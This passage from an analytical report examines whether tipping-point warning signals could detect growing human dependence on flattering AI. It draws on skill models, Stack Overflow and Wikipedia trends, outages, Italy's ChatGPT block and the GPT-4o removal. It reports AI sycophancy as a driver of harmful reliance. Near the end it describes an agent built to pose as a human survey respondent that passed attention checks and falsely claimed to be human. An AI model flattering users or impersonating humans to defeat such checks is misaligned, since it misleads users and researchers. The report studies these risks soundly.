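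Company logs could also supply the only resilience signal in this group. Outages, free trials and price changes disturb people's use of AI, and the logs record how quickly it returns to its usual level. A company could easily check this every day. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, recovery slowed well before the tipping point, but it also slowed when there was no tipping point. Recovery would also slow if the product had improved and trial users had good reason to stay. Slower recovery would therefore be a reason to test people's unaided skill, which usage logs don't record.

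The table ranks the signals by how directly they bear on the feedback between flattery and reliance.

| Signal | Type | Bearing on the feedback | Availability of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a model's agreeableness on whether users return | Level | Direct: measures how strong the feedback is | Poor: companies can test it, but the tests described here come without retention figures |
| How fast use returns to normal after an outage or free trial | Resilience | Fairly direct: shows how firmly current habits hold | Poor: in companies' daily logs |
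| How often users ask others, seek criticism or reject answers | Level | Fairly direct: shows whether correction still reaches them | Limited: one Anthropic snapshot from 2026 covers part of it |
| Gap between AI and human judges | Level | Partial: shows how much the AI favours its users | Good: anyone can repeat the 2025 test |
| Right answers that models abandon under objection | Level | Partial: shows whether the AI can correct its users | Good: several independent tests in 2026, but not comparable |
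| Sycophancy on fixed questions | Level | Partial: shows whether companies are adding flattery | Good: a series since 2024, and system cards with many new models |
| Share of people who ask AI for personal guidance | Level | Weak: rises with useful and harmful reliance alike | Fair: surveys and occasional company studies |

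## Signals in unaided skill, public knowledge and recovery

Usage logs can show how quickly people go back to AI after an outage, but not how well they coped without it. Measuring that requires tests of unaided skill, and a simple average of the scores can mislead. Public knowledge is easier to track because question sites and encyclopedias publish their records, though many things besides dependence on AI could explain a decline. The most direct test is to interrupt people's use of AI and time their recovery. Several interruptions have happened, but the studies of them measured people's output or opinions, not their unaided skill.

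### Who still has the skill

A survey of AI use and average unaided skill can give the same results for two populations in which skill is distributed differently between AI users and people who work alone. For example, in both populations 70 per cent of people might use AI and average skill might be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each person having either full skill or none. In the first, everyone who works alone is fully skilled, as are 43 per cent of AI users. In the second, half of the people who work alone and 64 per cent of AI users are fully skilled.

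In Lambiotte's model, if AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, the population whose independent workers are all skilled gives up AI, while everybody in the other population ends up using it. The outcomes differ because people copy others who visibly do well. Others can see an independent worker's skill, but an AI user's skill influences nobody until that person stops using AI, and by then some of it has gone. Skill therefore counts about three times as much towards a return to working without AI when an independent worker has it as when an AI user does. The ratio rises to about five if skills erode twice as fast.

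Lambiotte also tested which facts about a population's starting point best predict where it ends up. The table gives the results for 8,820 simulations that all began with 70 per cent AI users.

| Basis of the prediction | Outcomes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 71.4% |
| Average skill of the whole population | 85.6% |
| Average skill of independent workers and of AI users | 87.8% |
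| The same two averages, plus the variance of skill among independent workers | 96.7% |

Chance events in the simulations make it hard to improve on the last figure. The variance matters because the least skilled independent workers take up AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain. In four other settings, average skill predicted 81 to 97 per cent of outcomes, and the fullest description predicted 93 to 98 per cent. Average skill did best where 94 per cent of the simulations ended the same way, which made the outcome easy to predict.

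These results come from an uncalibrated model, and a real survey would also measure each person's skill with some error, which would weaken any prediction.

### What to survey

Frigerio and colleagues derived a relation that reveals how divided a population is. Once AI use and skills have settled, the gap in average skill between independent workers and AI users is

gap = Var(*s*) / [(1 − *η*)*x*(1 − *x*)].

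Here Var(*s*) is the variance of unaided skill in the whole population, *x* is the share of AI users, and *η* is the lowest level to which a user's skill falls.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people use AI, the floor is zero and average skill is 0.6. If the variance in skill is 0.06, the gap between independent workers and AI users is 0.06/0.24, or 0.25, so their averages are 0.70 and 0.45. If the variance is 0.12, the gap is 0.5 and the averages are 0.80 and 0.30. The second population is much more divided, although its average is the same.

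Researchers could also use the relation to estimate the floor, which matters because the two stable states disappear if AI users keep enough of their skill. With 40 per cent AI users, a gap of 0.3 and a variance of 0.036, 1 − *η* is 0.5, so long-term users would keep half of their skill. But the relation assumes that people differ in skill only because of their history with AI, when they also differ in talent and training, and tests are imprecise. If test errors added 0.012 to the variance, the estimated loss would rise from half to two thirds. Testing the same people twice would show how large these errors are, and scores from before they used AI would help account for differences in talent.

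The two models suggest testing three groups separately:

- **People who work without AI.** Others judge by their results whether working alone is worthwhile. Researchers should follow the same individuals, because the group's average can rise simply because its weakest members have left.
- **People who started using AI recently.** They still have much of their skill and would bring it with them if they stopped. With a half-life of 48 days, someone who started two months ago would have lost a little over half of what they stand to lose.
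- **Long-term users.** Their scores show where the decline levels off, and they are the people whose recovery matters most.

Young people who never learned the task without AI should be counted separately. Frigerio and colleagues also recommend recording how long people stick to their choice to use AI or not. Rising AI use would be more worrying if the skill of people who work without it were also falling.

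A test for sycophantic dependence has to cover judgement as well as school subjects. People could read scripted quarrels in which one side is clearly at fault and say who should apologise, sometimes from the point of view of the person in the wrong. They could also report who they last consulted about a quarrel of their own.

### Fewer questions in public

The monthly number of new questions on Stack Overflow, the public forum for programmers, has fallen by more than 99% since March 2014. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which uses the site's public database, counts 207,169 questions in that month, the busiest, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The count was 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. Recent counts vary with the date of the query, but the decline is clear. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions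 in July* (2026) gives a higher count than the 1,175 KIberblick found later.

The decline began long before ChatGPT, and many users blame strict moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. But the monthly count fell by an average of about 7 per cent a year from the peak to November 2022, and has fallen by about 71 per cent a year since then, so the earlier trend cannot explain most of the later drop.

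The kinds of questions that disappeared also point to AI. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. In a sample of questions about the programming language Python, graded by an AI model, basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total to 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics the site already had plenty of material on, where AI would be expected to do best.

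Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but their percentages are shares of a shrinking total. If the shares for Python applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen by about 86%, from roughly 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025. Easy questions would have fallen by an even larger percentage.

A smaller forum, for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, shows how a community can weaken without AI. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the community had already been losing its experts for years, and the share of accepted answers written by its highest-rated members fell from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022. If AI had taken the easy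 questions, one might also expect the remaining ones to shift towards the topics that had always been hardest to get answered, but they did not.

A forum could have its own tipping point even if nobody's skill declined. Fewer questions could lead experts to leave, and slower answers could then lead more people to ask a chatbot instead. Question counts alone cannot show whether this has happened. It would be evidence of a tipping point if people stayed away even after AI became worse or more expensive.

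Stack Overflow's old answers are still there, but solutions that people find in private chats are not added to them. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the site's head of community says critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their AI the same question and get five slightly different answers.

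People still ask each other for help in some places. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent in posts seeking information after ChatGPT's launch. It also cites an 8.3 per cent decline that Gao and Hahn found in Reddit's advice communities. That decline is much smaller than Stack Overflow's, but it is more relevant to sycophantic dependence because people in those communities ask strangers to judge their conduct.

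### Wikipedia's readers and editors

The evidence from Wikipedia is less alarming. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) covers 25 years of the English edition and reports an immediate drop in engagement when ChatGPT appeared. But on the pages where editors organise their work, the long-term trend did not change beyond what one would expect from the number of article edits. The paper also cites conflicting studies of readership. One found no effect on total page views, and another suggests larger effects on newer pages.

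Wikipedia may also be losing readers because Google now shows AI summaries, called AI Overviews, with its search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that these reduce visits to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. People who read the summaries have not necessarily decided to rely on AI, since Google shows them without being asked. The loss could still matter if fewer readers eventually means fewer editors. The number of active editors is therefore a better signal than the number of visits, and a decline would be worrying if it lasted several years.

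### Narrower ideas and borrowed words

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that a loss of diversity is an early warning that a population is becoming stuck in a false belief. In its mathematical model, an AI learns from its users' beliefs and passes a summary back to them. The summary already includes each user's own opinion, but users treat it as independent evidence and so count their opinions twice. The AI then learns from the resulting overconfident beliefs.

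The outcome depends on the number of users, *n*, the weight *λ*₁ that the AI gives to each user's belief, and the weight *λ*₂ that users give to the AI's. The population becomes confident of something false if

*nλ*₁*λ*₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 are enough. Flattery could raise *λ*₂, since Cheng and colleagues found that approval increased trust. But the users in this model never talk to one another, and Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

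They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model playing the people and the same model playing a trusted authority. The simulated people held views on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the authority summarised everybody's views, and the people then updated their own. Diversity fell steadily before opinion settled near one extreme. This shows that diversity can fall first, but language models may be more easily swayed by a summary than people are.

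Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

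Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. An update to the model might change what people use it for without changing what they believe, and a year of messages cannot show whether narrower ideas would broaden again. The data therefore provide some evidence of a loss of diversity but none of lock-in.

Measuring diversity across a population may also fail to detect the effects of sycophancy. A chatbot that gives everybody the same opinions makes people more alike, but one that agrees with everybody could leave the population as divided as before, or more so, while making each person harder to correct. Researchers should therefore also track how often individuals change their minds after meeting a good counterargument.

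AI has also affected how people speak. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 737,083 hours of unscripted podcast conversation. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT models used unusually often, rose to about 44 per cent above the expected level in the second year after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15 per cent below that level, as the models were changing and people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Other words typical of ChatGPT, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common.

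Changes in vocabulary are good evidence of contact with AI but poor evidence of dependence on it. In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues found that a short game with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words when they later described new pictures. But borrowing a word takes no effort, and even a large change in a population's vocabulary can reverse within a couple of years, as happened with "delve".

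### Whether anyone can still check

Public knowledge also depends on people who can spot mistakes. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, which found that the members with the highest reputations left at an accelerating rate. Counting the missing questions would understate the loss if these members stop checking answers altogether, but if they do the same work inside companies, society still benefits from it even though the public can no longer see it.

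Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* (2025) proposes comparing the growth of claims with the growth of the capacity to check them, and treats a sustained period in which claims grow faster as a sign of approaching collapse. The paper presents no data, and the measure could give very early alarms. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and can review 1,500. If submissions grow by 100 a year and capacity by 50, submissions outgrow capacity from the start, although the journal can review everything it receives for ten years.

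The time it takes to correct errors would be a more informative measure. Researchers could collect naturally occurring errors in Wikipedia articles of similar popularity, use the public edit histories to measure how long each one took to correct, and repeat this every year. An error is a small disturbance and its correction is a recovery, so this would be a resilience signal. Longer delays could also mean that the remaining errors had become harder to spot, for instance because AI text reads more plausibly, so researchers would have to compare errors that were equally hard to spot.

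### How to test recovery

A direct test of dependence would interrupt the use of AI on purpose, in five steps:

1. **Baseline.** Choose many similar groups, such as school classes or offices. Test their members' unaided skill several times, and record who uses AI and since when.
2. **Withdrawal.** Take AI away from randomly chosen groups for about 12 weeks while the others keep it. If people relearn a skill as fast as they lose it, with a half-life of 48 days, they should regain about 70 per cent of their loss in that time.
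3. **Recovery.** Test everybody's unaided skill every week or two. Record how fast it rises, where it levels off, and which tasks people skip or postpone.
4. **Return.** Give AI back at the same price and quality, and observe for several months who goes back to using it.
5. **Repetition.** Run the test again every year with new groups and equally difficult questions.

Suppose long-term AI users score 60 on a test of unaided skill, while comparable people who never relied on AI score 80. After four weeks without AI, the users reach 70, and they eventually return to 80. Five years later, a similar group of users also starts at 60 but takes eight weeks to reach 70 and never gets past 74. The slower and less complete recovery would be a warning even though the starting score has not changed, provided that both groups had once learned the skill and tried equally hard.

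The recovery step shows whether people can relearn, and the return step shows whether they want to. Taking AI away is like removing fish from a murky lake, because it disturbs the system without changing what drives it. A lasting difference between groups that went without AI and groups that kept it would suggest two stable states, as it would in the comparison of groups with different starting skills. Even if everyone goes back to AI, there may still be two stable states, because the interruption may have been too short to shift people from one to the other.

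For personal judgements, researchers would also record whether people turn to friends, relatives or professionals while they are without AI. They should not take AI away from people who use it because they cannot get other help.

### Outages and four days without AI

In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, made ChatGPT unavailable, and news reports described how much work this disrupted. Such outages are sudden and affect all users, so people cannot choose whether to take part. But they usually end before anyone could regain a skill, and a person who waits for the service to return may be able to do without it.

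*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten heavy users in South Korea were asked to work without language models for four days. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards and underestimated how long work would take. Some felt that the results were more their own. Asking other people for help felt like an imposition, but some who asked found it more useful than asking AI.

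All the participants said AI had hindered their learning, but Oh and colleagues did not test the participants' skills and caution against treating their difficulties without AI as a loss of skill. The participants may have been used to a different way of working. They also knew AI would be back within days, so postponing a task was often sensible. A longer period without AI would make waiting less attractive and show who could adapt.

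### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's block of ChatGPT in April 2023 is the best-studied interruption. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by adapting to work without it. Time spent looking for a way around the block may also have caused part of the drop.

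*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, also remained available in Italy, so the case shows the effects of losing one product more than the effects of losing AI.

*Beyond Code* (2025) found a more lasting effect among new users of the programming platform GitHub. Their productivity fell by 15.2 per cent during the ChatGPT block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it ended, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Over-reliance on ChatGPT could explain the fall, but it is less clear why new users were still less productive once they had ChatGPT back. The block may have disrupted their projects or routines in other ways.

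Italy blocked ChatGPT about four months after its release. Established skills had little time to fade, so the episode is more useful as a baseline than as a test of skill loss. If comparable programmers took much longer to recover from a similar interruption now, that would suggest a loss of resilience, although researchers would have to allow for how much more of the work AI does today.

### The removal of GPT-4o

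When OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who said losing GPT-4o was like losing a friend, and some who credited it with helping them through anxiety or depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English just after the switch and found similar grief, but also complaints that the new model reasoned badly.

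The protest shows that some users were strongly attached to a model known for sycophancy and that their reaction could change a company's decision, but not how common such attachment was. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted more than 57,000 posts from the campaign by theme, but people who switched models without complaint had no reason to join it.

The change from GPT-4o didn't test unaided judgement either, because users could switch immediately to GPT-5 or another chatbot. Surveying a random sample of GPT-4o's regular users before and after the change would have been more informative. It could have shown whom they consulted about personal problems and whether their judgements of other people's quarrels differed.

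### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The restrictions could last long enough for skills to change, and they apply to whole groups of pupils, which matters if pupils copy one another.

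Researchers could compare New York's oldest middle-school pupils with the youngest in high school, and check whether the gap between them has changed from earlier years. For Los Angeles, they would need to compare pupils with those in similar districts without a moratorium. Annual exams could show whether pupils ended up more skilled, but measuring how quickly they improved would require frequent short tests.

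Pupils can still use AI at home, so a weak effect might only mean that the ban barely reduced their use. If scores did rise, younger pupils might be learning a skill for the first time rather than recovering one, and schools might also have changed their teaching. The restrictions are too recent to have produced results. Lifting them could be as informative as introducing them, because it would show whether any difference from comparable districts lasted once the rules were the same again.

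| Signal | Type | Worrying change | Other possible causes | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill of independent workers, recent adopters and long-term users | Level | Falls among independent workers, or few recent adopters still have skill | People moving between groups, harder tests | Poor: mostly short experiments |
| Variance of skill and gap between groups | Level | Both grow while average skill stays the same | Differences in talent, test errors | Poor: needs the same survey |
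| Questions on public forums | Level | Stay low even if AI gets worse or dearer | Moderation, private channels | Good: monthly counts |
| Active Wikipedia editors | Level | Fall for several years | Search summaries that divert readers | Good: public records |
| Variety of ideas, and how often people change their minds | Level | Individuals consider less and resist good counterarguments | New users or new uses of AI | Limited: a year of chat logs for variety |
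| AI's favourite words in speech | Level | Weak signal even if they persist | Fashion | Good: podcasts |
| Time until someone corrects a public error | Resilience | Grows from year to year | Errors that are harder to spot | Fair: edit histories exist, but someone must find the errors |
| Speed and completeness of relearning without AI | Resilience | Recovery gets slower or stops short | Less effort, users who never learned the skill | Poor: past interruptions lack tests of unaided skill |

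## Where the analogy fails

AI can change faster than phosphorus, which builds up in a lake over years. A single company can control an AI system, and people, unlike algae, can respond to forecasts. AI can also distort the surveys and texts that researchers would use to measure its effects. Some of these differences only delay the warning signals or make them harder to interpret, but others can remove them.

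### AI that improves faster than people adjust

The usual warning signals rely on the driver changing much more slowly than the system recovers. Lambiotte simulated what happens when it doesn't. The value of AI-assisted work, measured on a scale where a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1, rose from 0.1 to 1.2, stayed there for a while, then fell back at the same speed. The table shows the value at which the share of AI users crossed one half.

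| Time the rise takes | As AI improves | As AI gets worse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70 years | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| About two years | 1.11 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| Folds, for comparison | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week and AI improves over two years, the share of AI users passes one half about 29 weeks after the fold. During those weeks, the state with little AI use no longer exists, but most people still work alone. Treating the whole gap as hysteresis would overestimate the hysteresis almost threefold. In the fast simulation, when fewer people switched at random, the population switched to AI only after AI had stopped improving.

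A record of past fluctuations is of little use here because it describes conditions that no longer hold. But researchers could still learn something by having some schools use one version of the AI for a year. If pupils' AI use and unaided skill levelled off, those schools would still have a stable state at that quality of AI. If AI use kept climbing and skill kept falling, they might already be past the fold.

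A fast driver can also cause a shift that a slow one would not. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. In the picture of a ball in a landscape, the valley keeps its shape but slides sideways, and the ball trails behind the lowest point. If the valley moves fast enough, the ball ends up on the other side of the hill. A simple equation for this is

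d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *p*)² − 1,

where *x* is the state and *p* is the driver. The bottom of the valley is at −1 − *p* and the hilltop at 1 − *p*, so they are always 2 apart. If *p* rises at a steady speed *r*, the ball settles at a distance of 1 − √(1 − *r*) behind the bottom. At a speed of 0.75, it trails by 0.5. Above a speed of 1, it cannot keep up at all, even though the valley is as deep as ever and there is no fold at any value of *p*.

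Since the valley does not weaken, Ashwin and colleagues saw no reason to expect the usual signals. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, found that the signals do appear, but late. They added random shocks to this model and let the driver speed up and then slow down. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the driver was moving fastest, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The system was most likely to tip about three normal recovery times after the driver's peak speed, so both signals still came first. But Ritchie and Sieber calculated them from the probabilities of all possible histories. A single society's record over a few recovery times would be too short to show either rise clearly.

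Results from other systems are mixed. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports that autocorrelation gave good warning in a laboratory device that breaks into strong oscillations, even when the researchers raised its voltage quickly. But sensors can measure such a device many times during each recovery, which is hard to do with people. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) studied a changing cloud system in which autocorrelation did not trend upward before tipping.

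Rate-induced tipping does not seem to be the main danger in the models of skill and AI use. In the simplest equations by Frigerio and colleagues, a population that lags behind improving AI has fewer AI users and more skill than it would at equilibrium. This lag keeps the population on the safe side, so a fast rise in AI capability that stops short of the fold cannot tip it.

The danger is greater where safeguards have to keep pace with AI. Suppose a school needs a year to adapt its exams and teaching to each new generation of AI. If a new generation arrives every two years, the school is on average half a generation behind, but if two arrive every year, it is two generations behind. If its safeguards fail when they are more than one and a half generations out of date, the faster pace causes a shift, even though the school could have coped with any single generation. The delay between new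 AI and new safeguards would then be a better warning sign than autocorrelation, and it is easy to measure.

### One update for millions of people

If a driver changes suddenly, recovery does not slow down beforehand. A company can change its chatbot for millions of people overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the main example of Frigerio and colleagues, an update that raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1 would push the population past the fold near 0.925 in one step. Records from before the update would correctly show a resilient population.

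Such a jump would appear in the data as a simultaneous break in every group that used the product, but not at first in groups that used a different product or none. The company could make this comparison deliberately by rolling out an update gradually and checking how it changed the behaviour of a few users before giving it to everyone. Tests of the model itself could also give warning, but only if someone ran them before the release.

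There may still be time to reverse a jump after it happens, depending on how long it has lasted compared with how quickly skills fade. In Lambiotte's simulations, an advantage for AI had to persist for months to have a lasting effect, whereas OpenAI began to withdraw its update within days.

A company can also change people's behaviour directly by switching AI on for everyone. Usage would then rise sharply, but the population might not have tipped. Suppose a new default puts 60 per cent of a fully skilled population onto AI while *b*ₐ is 0.6. In the model, AI-assisted work then yields 0.45 and unaided work still yields 1, so people go back to working alone if they can. If the default stayed in place and was hard to avoid, their skills would fade and they could no longer recover in this way.

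A society's exposure to jumps depends partly on the share of people who use the same supplier. This share is a level signal and does not predict when a jump will happen, but it limits how many people a single company's mistake can affect directly.

### Tipping by chance

In simulations by Park and colleagues, skill collapsed when AI was at about 85 per cent of a fully skilled person's ability. They explain that random events pushed people into dependence while the skilled state still existed. AI's ability stayed fixed within each simulation, so the system was not approaching a threshold and had no steady loss of resilience to detect. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that researchers still debate whether warning signals are useful for tipping caused purely by chance.

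Slow recovery can still be a sign that a population is easy to tip. In Park and colleagues' equations, a small increase in delegation fades at a rate proportional to 1 − *K*, where *K* is AI's ability on a scale that puts a fully skilled person at 1. The increase therefore takes 3.3 times as long to fade when *K* is 0.85 as when *K* is 0.5. Comparing populations with different AI might show this difference, although a record of a single population would show no trend.

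Chance matters less in large groups. Ritchie and Sieber give a standard approximation for the average time until random shocks carry a system over the hill:

*C* exp(Δ*U*/*D*).

Here Δ*U* is the height of the hill, *D* is the strength of the shocks and *C* depends on the landscape's shape. If people's random choices are independent, doubling the size of a group halves *D*. If Δ*U*/*D* is 5 for a group of 100 people, it is 10 for a group of 200, and the average wait is about 150 times as long. In Lambiotte's simulations, the boundary between populations that returned to independent work and those that stayed with AI was four to five times sharper with 50,000 people than with 5,000.

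Independent chance events tend to average out in a large population, so they are more likely to tip a school class or an office than a country. A shock that hits everybody, such as a long outage or a scandal, does not average out and could tip a country. For small groups, the useful signal would be the share of comparable groups that tip each year. If that share rose while the shocks stayed about the same size, the groups would probably be getting easier to tip.

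### What lies on the other side

The comparison with lakes also assumes that society has a second state to fall into. There may be none, even if AI use rises very steeply. In one of Lambiotte's examples, the crowding penalty is 0.3 and skills adapt four times as fast as people change how they work. AI use then rises from nobody to everybody as the value of AI-assisted work goes from 1 to about 1.1, and it falls along the same path if AI gets worse. On a graph of AI use over time, this steep rise could look just like a tipping point.

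Such a change can do a lot of harm without any hysteresis. When half the people in this example use AI, average skill is half of what it was. Lambiotte's formula for weak competition between the two ways of working gives an average skill of about 0.9 for people who work alone and about 0.1 for AI users. Level signals are more useful than resilience signals here, because no hidden threshold makes the present level misleading. The best level signals would be the skill of each group and the gap between them.

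The other state may also be less extreme than total dependence. Frigerio and colleagues found that a population can tip from partial to nearly complete AI use if the crowding penalty grows quickly at first and then levels off, and they cite an estimate of crowding that follows this pattern. A researcher who looked only for a shift from no AI to universal AI could miss this change.

Slow recovery also does not show which way a system will go. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for early warning signals in individual students' mathematics practice. Almost 78 per cent of the students who showed them later had a major change in their grades, but the signals indicated only that the students' present state was becoming less stable. In a society that already depended on AI, slower recovery might mean that a return to independent work was near. *Regime shifts and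 transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) suggests using the signals to find times when efforts to change a system may be more likely to succeed.

### Shocks that grow or hit everyone

Shocks are likely to grow as people give AI more of their work, because the same outage interrupts more of it. Rising variance would then show that people relied on AI more, but not that their habits were closer to a tipping point.

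Autocorrelation is a better guide, as long as the shocks remain independent. Measuring recovery after a known interruption, as a share of the initial change, is better still. If AI use fell by 40 per cent in one outage and by 80 per cent in another, and recovered half of each drop within three days, resilience would be the same in both cases.

Shared shocks, such as an outage of a popular chatbot, make schools look more closely connected than they are. Researchers could subtract the average change across all schools from the change in each one. This removes the shared shock but keeps each school's own fluctuations, and the important measure is how quickly the school recovers from those. This method works less well if an outage affects some schools much more than others.

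### The claim that collapse gives no warning

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, make a more sweeping claim, that a large class of self-reinforcing systems collapses without any of the usual signals. They model a system that repeatedly chooses among *N* options, for example a language model that is trained again and again on its own output. In every round, the share *P* of each option becomes

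(1 − *β*)*Pᵅ*/*Z* + *β*/*N*.

The exponent *α* measures how strongly the system favours options that are already common, *β* is the share of new material, and *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. Once *α* exceeds 1/(1 − *β*), equal shares become unstable and one option takes over. With 50 options and a *β* of 0.003, entropy drops by about 70 per cent at the threshold.

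The standard theory of critical slowing down was derived for folds, where the change is discontinuous. Truong and Truong nevertheless argue that slowing down occurs only before continuous changes, so a sudden drop like this one gives no warning. They accept that the signals work for ecosystems with folds, but wrongly describe those changes as continuous. The confusion may come from physics, where a discontinuous change such as freezing can happen while the old state is still stable, so nothing needs to slow down first.

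Truong and Truong's own proof shows that the old state loses its stability gradually, which is what matters here. When shares are nearly equal, each round multiplies a small deviation by (1 − *β*)*α*, which reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. This factor is the *φ* that gives the lag-1 autocorrelation. The table shows what follows when *β* is 0.003 and small random shocks of constant size disturb the shares.

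| *α* | Autocorrelation | Rounds until 37% of a deviation is left | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 77 | 39 |

Entropy is a poor measure for detecting this. It peaks when the shares are equal, so a deviation one tenth as large lowers it by only about a hundredth as much. Entropy also recovers more and more slowly near the threshold, but tracking the shares of individual options would work better.

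Truong and Truong could still be right about particular collapses, but for other reasons. They estimate that common settings for retraining a language model on its own output are already past the threshold, so the system never approaches it. A sudden increase in *α* would also leave no time for a warning. And since the collapsed state is already stable just below the threshold, a large shock could tip the system slightly before it gets there.

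*Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (Hastings and Wysham, 2010) makes a better argument. The usual signals require a smooth landscape, in which the valley flattens before it disappears. Hastings and Wysham argue that nonlinear dynamics and a variable environment often produce landscapes that are not smooth, and they support this with simulations of several ecosystems under slowly changing conditions. According to the Deccan Herald's report on the study, their findings may also apply to systems that involve human behaviour.

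Institutional rules can create abrupt thresholds. Suppose a school cancels its course in unaided writing if fewer than ten pupils enrol. As interest declines, average enrolment falls from 20 to 12, but it still returns to its average just as quickly after a good or bad year. Autocorrelation therefore stays the same until one bad year ends the course, and then its teacher leaves. The remaining warning sign is the margin above the cut-off, which anyone who knows the rule can calculate. Similar margins might exist for the number of moderators on a forum or of teachers who can still teach without AI.

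### AI in the measurements

Monitoring a society requires honest answers from people, and AI can now answer in their place. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person with an age, income and education. The agent remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

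This shows what an agent can do when someone tells it to pose as a human, not how often agents do so. The browser agents tested in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often disclosed that they were AI and refused surveys meant for people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the threat, although one of these critics works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it.

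The best figures come from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tried their tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4 per cent failed. On seven online platforms, the share who failed ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

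Zhang and colleagues asked participants on MTurk and in person how ethical it was to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk but only 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. Someone who ran this survey on MTurk every year could have mistaken a growing number of AI agents for growing public acceptance of AI.

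Online tests of unaided skill could be even more misleading. Suppose people's true average score falls from 60 to 55, while the share who secretly use AI rises from 5 to 30 per cent. If AI always scores 95, the measured average rises from about 62 to 67, so greater reliance on AI would look like an improvement in skill. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot study on Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. They may not all have used AI, but people could easily cheat in the same way on a skill test taken at home.

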